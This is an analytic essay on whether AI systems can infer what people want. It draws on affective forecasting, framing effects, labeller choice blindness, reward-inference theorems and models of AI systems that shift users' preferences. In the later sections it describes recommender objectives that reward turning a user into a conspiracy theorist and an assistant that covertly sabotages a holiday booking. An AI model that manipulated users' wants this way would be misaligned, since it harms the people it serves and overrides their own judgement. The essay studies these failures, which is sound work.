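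Other psychologists dispute how much of this error is real. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* reports the view of Levine and colleagues that much of it comes from the questionnaires. They argue that people can accurately predict how they will feel about an event, and go wrong mainly when asked about their feelings in general. According to *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, some studies find that people overestimate the strength of their future feelings, some that they underestimate it, and some that they predict it correctly. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* notes that there is more agreement that people can usually tell whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant.

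Errors in everyday forecasts are less dramatic. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) followed 209 people for a week and asked them each evening how they would feel the next day. Participants overestimated their positive feelings by only two or three points out of 100. They were worse at predicting which days would be better than usual. When they expected a day to be ten points above their norm, it turned out about three points above it. For the week as a whole, they expected their negative feelings to average 40, and afterwards rated them at 32.

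The accountant's belief that she would enjoy explaining fractions to eleven-year-olds is therefore worth taking seriously, more so than her belief that failing the training year would ruin her life.

### Construction

The experiments on preference construction suggest that people sometimes have no definite preference to be wrong about, whereas people who misjudge how long they will grieve are wrong about a real feeling.

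In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked 173 students to choose one bet from each of several pairs. Each pair had a safe bet, with a very likely small win, and a long shot, with a less likely large win. In a typical pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost equal, $3.95 and $3.94. Later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and 73% of them put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

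The usual explanation is that people think more about the chance of winning when they choose between bets, and more about the size of the prize when they price them. Both are sensible ways to think about a bet, and neither is a better guide to the student's true preference. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) note that people's preferences also shift when researchers ask for a rating, and that survey answers depend on the wording and order of the questions. They conclude that asking about a preference affects how it forms.

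In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem, published in 1981, participants imagined that an unusual disease was expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes for fighting it. The procedure was the same for both groups, and only the description of the programmes differed. One group of 152 people read about lives saved, and the other group of 155 read about deaths.

| Description | The certain programme | The gamble | Chose certainty | Chose the gamble |
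|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

Each programme saves 200 people on average, and the two descriptions of each programme seem to describe the same result. Different people read each version, so the experiment does not show that any particular person would answer inconsistently. But if the two groups were alike, and each person would have given one answer to each version, then at least 72 + 78 − 100 = 50% of people would have chosen certainty when reading about lives saved and the gamble when reading about deaths. The other half could have had a settled view, with 22% always choosing certainty and 28% always gambling.

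One can object that the wording is not quite equivalent, since "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean at least 200. Still, the Many Labs replication project repeated the problem in 36 samples in 2014 and found the same shift, about half as large.

Not every preference can be changed by rewording the options. Koralus (2025, *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*) thinks that popular books have made framing effects look much easier to find than they are, and that for many choices a large range of equivalent descriptions gives roughly the same result. He cites the economist John List's finding that trading experience weakens the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. This suggests that the inconsistency is partly due to inexperience.

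Koralus also mentions a 2022 paper on nudges by Maier and colleagues. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing any option, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. Maier and colleagues argued that no evidence for nudging remained after they corrected for journals' preference for positive results. This matters here because nudges are meant to exploit the same sensitivity to presentation that people show in the disease problem. But the average effect of very different interventions can be close to zero even if a few of them work well, and if a nudge fails to change what people do about their pensions, that does not show they had a firm view beforehand. The result is better evidence against the power of small changes in presentation than against the general claim that people construct their preferences.

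List's result is more useful for predicting when people will construct their preferences. It suggests they are more likely to do so when choosing a career than when buying their usual weekly groceries, because hardly anybody has practice at choosing a career. The accountant, for example, has done it only once, in her twenties.

### Change

Some wants are clear but change as time passes. Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is available now, is a well-studied example. Suppose the accountant values anything she can't have immediately at 80% of what it would be worth to her now. If someone offers her £100 in twelve months or £110 in thirteen, the offers are worth £80 and £88 to her, so she chooses the £110. A year later she can have the £100 immediately, but the £110 is still a month away and worth only £88 to her, so she takes the £100. Her choice has changed although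 the offers are the same and she has learned nothing new. Kanwal and Tran cite studies that found this pattern in the timing of effort, in people's finances and in whether patients keep to their treatment.

It would also explain her three years of bookmarks. Every Sunday she plans to fill in the application on Wednesday, and every Wednesday she puts it off because the form is a nuisance now and the new career is years away. The reversal is so regular that what she wants may not be changing. She has two lasting wants, an easy evening and a different job, and she acts on the one she can satisfy sooner. An assistant that learned only from what she does on Wednesdays would conclude that she was happy in finance.

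Other changes depend on circumstances. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which hunger, arousal and scarcity altered people's patience or their attitude to risk. Choosing can also change a preference, because people often come to like what they chose more and what they rejected less. This happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. In the Singapore study of choice blindness, people's preferences shifted towards the face they believed they had chosen, even when the experimenters had swapped it. The shift did not last for days or weeks.

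The shifts are larger over decades. In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, adolescents care more about novelty and their peers' approval, while older people care more about emotional stability and close relationships. Personality also changes over adulthood, generally towards more self-control and longer-term thinking. These changes are slow, so they are unlikely to alter what the accountant wants before she finishes her training year.

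Broad values, such as security, achievement and concern for others, seem to change least. Kanwal and Tran write that people across cultures organise their values along the same few dimensions, and that these values persist over time, although they differ between generations who grew up with different levels of economic security. Their paper argues that alignment should stop treating preferences as fixed, which makes their acceptance that values are relatively steady somewhat more credible. But a society's average values can stay the same while individuals' values change in opposite directions, so this doesn't prove that any one person's values are steady. Steady values also leave many choices open, including the accountant's.

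### Judgements of AI answers

Labellers who compare chatbot replies usually judge unfamiliar text about somebody else's question, with nothing of their own at stake. If people construct preferences mainly when they have little experience or interest, we would expect labellers to do so.

People often disagree about which of two AI replies is better. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people on the research platform Prolific compare replies from a public Anthropic dataset, and they agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time. When the dataset was new, Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the labellers 63% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. If two people each pick the better reply with probability *a*, independently of each other, they agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Agreement of 63% then corresponds to each being right about three-quarters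 of the time, and 56% to about two-thirds.

That calculation assumes that one reply really is better, but labellers with firm but different tastes would produce the same figures. Researchers would have to give the same labeller the same pair twice to tell whether labellers waver or differ in taste.

A mismatch between two kinds of feedback on the same answers is harder to explain by differences in taste. In 2023 Bansal and co-authors collected feedback by asking for a score for each answer and by asking which of two answers was better. The preferences they inferred from the two methods disagreed about 60% of the time, for both people and AI annotators. Some of this probably reflects coarse scales, since a person can give two answers the same score and still slightly prefer one. But the disagreement also resembles Lichtenstein and Slovic's result, with scores in place of prices. The models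 of 2023 are out of date, but developers who collect feedback still have to choose how to ask for it.

The PRISM dataset (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) records both what people say they want from a chatbot and what they prefer in use. About 1,500 people from 75 countries answered a survey, then talked to language models and rated the replies. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues report in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) that the preferences people showed in conversation differed from the ones they had stated beforehand. They take this as a reason to align systems with explicit principles, arguing that people are better at stating rational rules than at following them. But the difference does not settle which set of preferences is the better guide, since a person who says in a survey that she wants blunt answers may learn that she doesn't when she gets one.

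Wu's main experiment tested for choice blindness in this kind of work. Participants picked the better of two replies, and a new page then asked them to justify the choice. On four trials each, the page showed the reply they had rejected instead of the one they had picked. Participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page instead showed a reply that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

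Wu showed that labellers don't hold their choices firmly enough to defend them a moment later, which is a weaker finding than that the choices were arbitrary. The 91% does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because in a normal pipeline nobody swaps the replies, and the platform records the choice the labeller made before the justification page. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, so the objection that Grassi and colleagues raised applies here too. However, the justifications for swapped replies were as long as the genuine ones and took as much time to write, so a company could not rely on length or writing time to identify the labellers who had a reason.

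Replacing the labellers with language models does not obviously help. Wu told fifteen models, none of them a current frontier system, that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some relied on their own written reasoning to notice the error. Without that reasoning in the conversation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the experimenter described a model's choice correctly but pressed it to change its mind, the typical model did so in about 91% of cases.

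The effect of unreliable labels depends on which labels are unreliable. Wu trained reward models on data with some of the labels deliberately reversed. Reversing a random 10% lowered the smaller of two models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences left the reward signal largely intact, but reversing the 30% with the closest preferences, where people are most likely to waver, nearly destroyed it.

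### Which wants people know

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Bau's. People know fairly well what matters to them in familiar choices, and Morris and colleagues found that people knew this much better than specialists expected. People can usually tell whether an experience will be pleasant, and their broad values are probably more stable than their other wants. They know much less about why they chose something and how long a disappointment will hurt. When the options are close, unfamiliar or of little interest to them, they may not have a ranking until somebody asks for one.

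The accountant has wants of both kinds. She is a fairly reliable judge of whether she would like more company at work and whether she worries about the mortgage. She is much less reliable on whether she prefers teaching to finance, or how much salary she would give up for it, because she has never had to make that trade. The error rate in the off-switch game therefore varies across one person's preferences. An assistant could reasonably trust her on the parts of the decision that resemble choices she has made before, and treat her first answer about the rest as tentative.

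## Can a system work out what someone wants from inconsistent choices?

The comparison formula can turn the answers to the disease problem into rewards. Of the people who read about lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme, so its fitted reward is ln(0.72/0.28) = 0.94 higher than the gamble's. Of those who read about deaths, only 22% chose the certain programme, and the difference is ln(0.22/0.78) = −1.27. The two fits give clear but opposite preferences.

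A developer who didn't know that the wording mattered would pool the answers. About 47% of all 307 people chose the certain option, which gives a gap of −0.13. According to the pooled model, then, people barely care which programme the government adopts. It predicts a nearly even split under either wording, but neither group's split was close to even.

Even the direction of the pooled preference depends on how many participants read each wording. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* reports results for the same problem from 42 countries during the pandemic. In that survey, 66% chose certainty under the first wording and 37% under the second. Pooling those answers gives a gap of +0.06, a slight preference for certainty over the gamble. With the original figures, the pooled gap would be zero if 56% of participants had read the wording about lives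 saved. If more had read it, the pooled preference would be for certainty, and if fewer had, it would be for the gamble.

A term for the effect of the wording could explain the inconsistent choices, but at least three versions of that term fit the data exactly, so the data can't determine which is right.

| Assumption about the wording | Gap in reward, certain programme minus gamble | Conclusion |
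|---|---|---|
| "Lives saved" is neutral and "deaths" distorts | +0.94 | People want certainty |
| "Deaths" is neutral and "lives saved" distorts | −1.27 | People want the gamble |
| Both distort equally, in opposite directions | −0.16 | People are almost indifferent |

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, held that a rational person's preference should not reverse when the description of the options changes. By that standard, someone whose preference reverses has made a mistake, but the standard doesn't identify which answer is wrong.

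### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which is the process, including any biases, that turns the reward into actions. The observer sees only the actions. To make the observer's job as easy as possible, they assume it already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer could not help.

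Even this observer cannot recover the reward. The accountant bookmarks teaching courses and never enrols, and one would ordinarily say that she wants to teach and keeps putting it off. These accounts fit her behaviour equally well:

- She is perfectly rational, and her reward function gives a point for whatever she in fact does and nothing for anything else. She wants to bookmark courses and not enrol.
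- She is anti-rational and always picks the worst action available. Her reward function is the negative of the one above, so she hates bookmarking courses, which is why she does it.
- She has no wants at all. Her planner produces the same actions whatever the reward is.

All of them predict exactly what she will do next Wednesday, so we can't tell them apart by testing their predictions. Ng and Russell had already found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, but they assumed that the person acts optimally. Under that assumption, watching the person in enough different environments narrows the possibilities down to rewards that rank everything the same way. Observation can't narrow them down that far if the person might be irrational in some unknown way.

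Scientists usually choose the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. If a pair fits the accountant's behaviour, running the planner on the reward generates that behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Each of the three strange accounts adds only a few lines of code to that description, so each is about as simple as an explanation can be.

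Simplicity also doesn't distinguish the ordinary account from its mirror image, which reverses the signs of both the reward and the planner, because reversing two signs takes very little code. An assistant that settled on the mirror image would predict her choices just as well, but it would try to give her the opposite of what she wants.

The proof works only if the programming language can express these operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the ordinary account is *more* complex than the strange ones, in which case choosing the simplest account would rule it out. They argue that a full account would have to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their conjecture seems plausible, but the problem with the mirror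 image doesn't depend on it.

They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that it cannot get these from observation. They don't despair over this, because people judge what others want all the time and often agree, so people must share some such assumptions. Researchers still need to find out which assumptions are enough and how much damage a wrong one does.

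### Learning the biases from data

One proposal is for the system to learn a person's biases together with their wants. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system that allows only for random error can't detect that the student underestimated the work. A system that assumes the wrong bias may do worse. If it attributes the student's late nights to present bias, it might infer that the student enjoys them and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

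Shah and colleagues tested the idea on twelve simulated people moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly. The others included some who gave in to nearby temptations, some who looked only a few steps ahead, and some who were over- or underconfident about slipping. Half also made random errors. The researchers used a neural network to model how the simulated people planned, and measured how much of the available reward a system would collect for the person if it acted on the wants it had inferred.

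| How the system modelled the person | Share of possible reward, average |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the biases first, on tasks where it knew the reward | 89.5% |
| Learned biases and rewards together, starting from a near-rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned biases and rewards together, with no starting point | 2.6% |

So learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, provided that the researchers supplied either some known rewards or the assumption that people are nearly rational. Without either, the system learned almost nothing about what anyone wanted, yet it predicted behaviour better than the other methods did. In new grids, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from a near-rational planner, so a developer who checked only the predictions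 would have chosen it. It also scored the same 2.6% for all twelve people, which suggests that the network had stopped using the reward and was reproducing their habits. This is very close to the accountant with no wants.

Using a neural network as the planner also made the system's inferences less accurate. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the system inferred enough to collect 98% of the reward with an exact planner, but about 87% with the neural network. Shah and colleagues thought this loss outweighed the benefit and recommended a middle ground between learning from data and building in known biases. Better networks should reduce the loss, but they would still need the starting assumption. The method also treats a person's biases as the same across tasks, which Shah and colleagues admit is a strong assumption. It doesn't hold for the accountant, who files her clients' tax returns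 a month early but can't finish her own application form.

If a system knows how a person is biased, though, it can learn more from their choices than from a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a place with a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from it whatever rewards are on offer, so the system can't tell from their choice which reward they would prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a system that knows they are an optimist can infer their preference.

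### Assumptions that people already share

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more principled starting point, resource rationality, which treats apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited time and attention. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. This assumption rules out the anti-rational accountant, because nobody saves effort by working out the worst thing to do. It also gives a reason to trust some choices more than others, since a decision that took her a month is better evidence of what she wants than a click that took a second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that resource rationality may avoid the theorem's problem.

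It does so by adopting a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary, so it answers the theorem without refuting it. They had considered the idea and found it extremely difficult to apply. They also object that explaining biases as good solutions for an ancestral environment assumes that people's goals are roughly what evolution selected for. Resource rationality also doesn't resolve the disease problem. It can explain why people answer quickly from whichever description they read, but not which answer they would keep if they thought for longer, or whether they would all keep the same one.

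Language is probably the best source of the missing assumptions. People constantly write about what they meant to do but didn't, and which choices they regret. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that language models trained on this text may approximate the meaning of words such as "helpful" and "honest", and that developers could build this knowledge into more structured models of how people decide. If the accountant writes "I keep meaning to apply", a system that understands English can reasonably infer that she is putting it off.

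The theorem also applies to what people say, because speaking is behaviour, and an anti-rational person would presumably say the opposite of what helps them. The system therefore has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. This is much safer than assuming perfect rationality, and everyone who talks to other people already does it. They also make assumptions based on a shared human nature, such as that other people dislike pain and get tired.

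How someone reaches a decision is also evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but anyone who could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob would know what she wanted. This is harder with real people, because somebody has to interpret their thinking, and the people at Nisbett and Wilson's stocking table were confidently wrong about their own.

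Together these replies make the theorem much less of a problem for everyday purposes. No sensible developer will build an assistant that treats the accountant as trying to be miserable. The theorem still matters where reasonable people disagree about what counts as a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite plenty of evidence that they do. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Seeing the accountant save more bookmarks won't settle whether she is procrastinating, as her sister might say, or likes having a dream and would hate the job, as an old friend might say.

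### When choices and considered wants come apart

Some inconsistencies follow a pattern that a model can describe. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly all the crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may hope that somebody will take it away. If the bowl held salad instead, refilling it would probably be right.

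Their model splits a user of an online platform into an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. After each post or video, there is a probability p that system 1 wants another, in which case the user carries on automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides. System 2 gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item its interest continues with probability q. Each item also costs W, the value of doing something else with the time. If the user visits at all, then on average

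items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the time when system 2 is interested, and the second covers the time afterwards, when the user is stuck. Suppose v = 2 and W = 1, so each item is worth a net 1 while interest lasts and −1 after that.

| Content | Items consumed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.8, p = 0 | 5 | 5 |
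| q = 0.8, p = 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| q = 0.8, p = 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| q = 0.8, p = 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| q = 0.9, p = 0 | 10 | 10 |

A platform that measures only the number of items cannot distinguish the last two rows, although one user gets nothing from the visit and the other gets the most in the table. Engagement rises steadily as the platform makes its content harder to put down, until p passes 5/6. Beyond that point the visit has negative value for the user, who quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform changes only how hard its content is to put down, the content that maximises engagement always gives the user zero value.

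The platform in this model tries to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it treats their behaviour as a record of their preferences. Bau's genie makes the same mistake when it gives nervous eaters too many sweets. Not every appeal to impulse is bad. If the content that is harder to put down is also better, engagement and value rise together for a while before they diverge. In the model, system 2 decides whether to visit, so return visits are better evidence of what people want than time spent on the platform.

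Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. This is again a normative assumption. It is usually reasonable, but many people later wish they had been less sensible.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for this kind of gap on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

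Overall, readers liked the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm slightly better than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they liked the algorithm's selection less, by 0.18. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and, taken together, left readers feeling worse about the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so on politics, the ranking that increased time spent chose tweets that readers said they wanted less. For other tweets, engagement was a tolerable guide to what readers wanted, or at least no worse than showing them the latest tweets.

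Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person said they wanted. The result was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So what people said they wanted was calmer than what they clicked on, but it showed no more openness to the other side. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. There may also have been few civil tweets from the other side to promote, since each person had only about twenty to choose from.

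A newer audit suggests that the important difference may be between kinds of behaviour, not simply between behaviour and words. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They compared the importance each user gave to 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts correlated slightly negatively with users' values (−0.15), and more negatively for Democrats.

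Likes and reposts also matched people's values. Replies didn't match Democrats' values and barely matched Republicans', perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. Replies made up under 7% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but X's published weights have given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This explanation is still a hypothesis, since the engagement data came from only 149 people and nobody varied the weights. If it is right, a system could learn a good deal from behaviour by giving more weight to deliberate acts, such as following an account, and less to arguments with strangers.

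### When there is no single answer

The accountant may not have a single considered want, even a well-hidden one, though the discussion so far has assumed she does. Suppose she can't choose between teaching and finance, and her firm offers her another £500 a year. If she had valued the two careers exactly equally, the extra money should decide the matter. If she still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and they cite experiments that found such gaps in some people's preferences.

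Someone may waver between teaching and finance, and keep wavering even if the finance job pays £500 more. A reward function can't represent the two careers as unranked, because it gives each a number, and two numbers are either equal or unequal. A reward function fitted to her choices will score the careers equally, which implies that an extra £500 is enough to decide between them. Other representations can leave the ranking open. One could give each career a range, say 4 to 9 for teaching and 5 to 7 for finance, and rank them only when the ranges don't overlap. Raising the range for finance to between 5.1 and 7.1 would still leave them unranked. Another could keep separate scores for pay and meaning, and rank one career above the other only if it does at least as well on both.

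Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling the whole decision in three stages, which they call Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide. The accountant would first evaluate each career separately by the things she cares about, such as security, usefulness and time with her children. She would then try to work out how much of one is worth how much of another in her present circumstances. This may produce a full ranking or leave some careers unranked, and she would decide using whatever ranking she has. A reward model would treat her inconsistent choices as noise, but an assistant using this staged model could notice that only the trade-off keeps changing.

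This model is a proposal, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim that people go through all the stages for every decision. It also makes inference harder in one respect, because each stage adds something hidden that the system could get wrong, which creates more ways to explain the same choices. The researchers accept that decisions alone may not reveal enough about people's values, which is partly why they turn to language.

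*The self-unalignment problem*, a blog post based mainly on the ideas of the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, suggests that a person may not have a single set of goals to align with. It models a person as parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a process that combines what the parts want into action. "What a person wants" could then mean what the parts want, the best possible bargain between them, or whatever the combining process currently produces.

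An assistant that serves the separate parts of a person can end up overruling the person. In the post's example, someone asks an assistant to find a nice holiday destination for them and their partner. The assistant simulates years of the user's inner dialogue, concludes that they secretly want to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a row. A defender of intent alignment would object that no assistant trying to do what its user wants would do this without asking. That is a fair objection, but the user's answer would come from the same process of combining the parts that the assistant had decided to bypass.

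A better bargain between the conflicting parts of a person seems more promising, but somebody has to choose the terms. Kulveit's post cites a theorem by Andrew Critch showing that an efficient compromise between parties with different beliefs must, over time, come to favour whichever party predicts events best. The part of the accountant that understands pensions would gradually gain more weight than the part that likes classrooms but can't explain why. Consulting her preferences about her own preferences may only reproduce the problem, since these can conflict too.

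The toy model isn't evidence that people really consist of parts, and many requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet, involve no conflict between parts. But a developer who ignores the conflict still chooses one of these readings, most often the last, because the output of the combining process is what a system can observe. Suppose the accountant asks for help to get more done at work. An assistant could raise her output by making her care less about her friends, her family and her Sunday football, which compete for her attention. She would get exactly what she asked for, and might even approve of the change.

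## What happens when the system changes what people want?

Whether such an assistant has helped the accountant depends on whether we ask her before or after it changes what she cares about. This problem doesn't arise in most alignment methods because they assume that a person's preferences stay the same.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that assumption. They define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), which extends the standard model of sequential choice. The standard model has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each state, and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds a set of cognitive states, written θ, which cover anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function,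 and the rule for what happens next covers the person as well as the world:

P(next state, next θ | current state, current θ, action)

The system's actions can change what the person wants, just as they can change anything else. Sometimes one course of action is best according to every set of preferences θ the person could come to have, so it doesn't matter which θ counts. Carroll and colleagues call all other cases normatively ambiguous, and in those somebody has to choose which one to use.

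### The conspiracy example

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them, so the first one is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that is worth +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his old self. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0, and that the system adds up Bob's reactions as they happen, as a recommender system does when it counts clicks. Showing him conspiracy theories for H steps then scores

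−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

A system that plans one step ahead would lose 100 by influencing him, so it leaves him alone. With two steps it would break even, and with more than two it does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him one, which scores 800 over ten steps.

The same ten steps get very different scores if somebody else's evaluation counts.

| Who evaluates all ten steps | Score |
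|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | +800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +1,000 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |

Most people will think the original Bob is right, but nothing in the mathematics favors him. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story about the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. If the example were about morning runs instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob hated running until he got into the habit, it might be sensible to ignore his first reaction.

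The example also doesn't depend on Bob being unusually gullible. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a person with two possible cognitive states, where the change is permanent and nothing happens by chance. Suppose the changed person would get a higher long-run average reward by their own standards than the unchanged person could get by theirs. Then a system that adds up reactions as they happen, and plans far enough ahead, does best by making the change. They call this an incentive for reward influence, which an objective has when every policy that is best under it makes the person's reward function develop differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing.

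Making the system short-sighted would protect Bob, but not everyone. Clickbait gets a click immediately but makes users trust later recommendations less. A system that looks only one step ahead will always choose it, while one that looks further ahead can learn that the lost trust outweighs the click. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. A longer horizon gives a system more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from that influence, but it also makes later losses, such as lost trust, count against the system.

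### Eight answers to whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person evaluates what the system does.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influence |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Influence that pays immediately |
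| Initial reward | The person at the start | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | No improvement on how they would have developed anyway |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers select | Lock-in to the designers' selection |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system leaves the development of their wants unchanged | Excessive caution |
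| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | Excessive caution |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to final reward, because labellers judge an answer after they have read it. An answer that persuades the labeller counts as good, even if the labeller would have objected to the persuasion beforehand. These comparisons are simplified. RLHF also resembles myopic reward, because labellers often judge one turn at a time. And even when the objective rewards influencing people, training may not produce a system that does so.

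A system that evaluates everything by the person's initial preferences gains nothing from winning over the later person, but it can also prevent changes that would be good for them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he happens to abandon those beliefs, it will convert him back. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy thinking habits. The chatbot would encourage those habits even if Charlie was about to start doubting them.

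Relying on a person's original preferences can also fail in the opposite direction. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and with encouragement from his AI assistant he becomes one. He then finds that he hates it, a loss of 10 per step by his new standards. His original preferences still favor poetry, so a system that follows only those keeps encouraging him even though he is miserable. The system had no incentive to change Derek's preferences, but it changed them by giving him what he asked for. The accountant could be in the same position after a year of teaching.

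Natural shifts reward and privileged reward are meant to be better standards than the starting point. The natural standard allows for people growing up and changing their minds, but under it an AI gets no credit for helping someone become wiser than they would have been alone, which is much of what a tutor or therapist is for. A privileged standard can be as wise as its designers, but they have to decide what wisdom is. One example is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. Both the natural and privileged standards can also lead to the same result as in Derek's case.

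### Why the safest rule may permit only inaction

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, comes closest to guaranteeing that nobody ends up worse off. A policy may change what the person wants, but it qualifies only if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the qualifying policies, the system picks one that it cannot improve for any version without making it worse for another.

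The original Bob rates every conspiracy theory at −100, so he vetoes any policy that includes one. The only policy left is doing nothing, which always passes because it is the standard of comparison and cannot be worse than itself.

Versions of the person who may never exist also get a veto. Suppose an assistant could, with enough effort, persuade the accountant to despise schools. That version of her would reject any policy of helping with her teaching application, even though nobody intends to create that version. A more persuasive system can bring about more versions of her, so the rule may forbid it from doing things that a less persuasive system would be allowed to do.

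Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, and that alignment becomes trivial without some further standard for judging changes in preference. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, but reply that if no action is unambiguously good, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. That seems right for a system that recommends videos, but not for one that gives career advice, because the accountant has to choose something with or without help.

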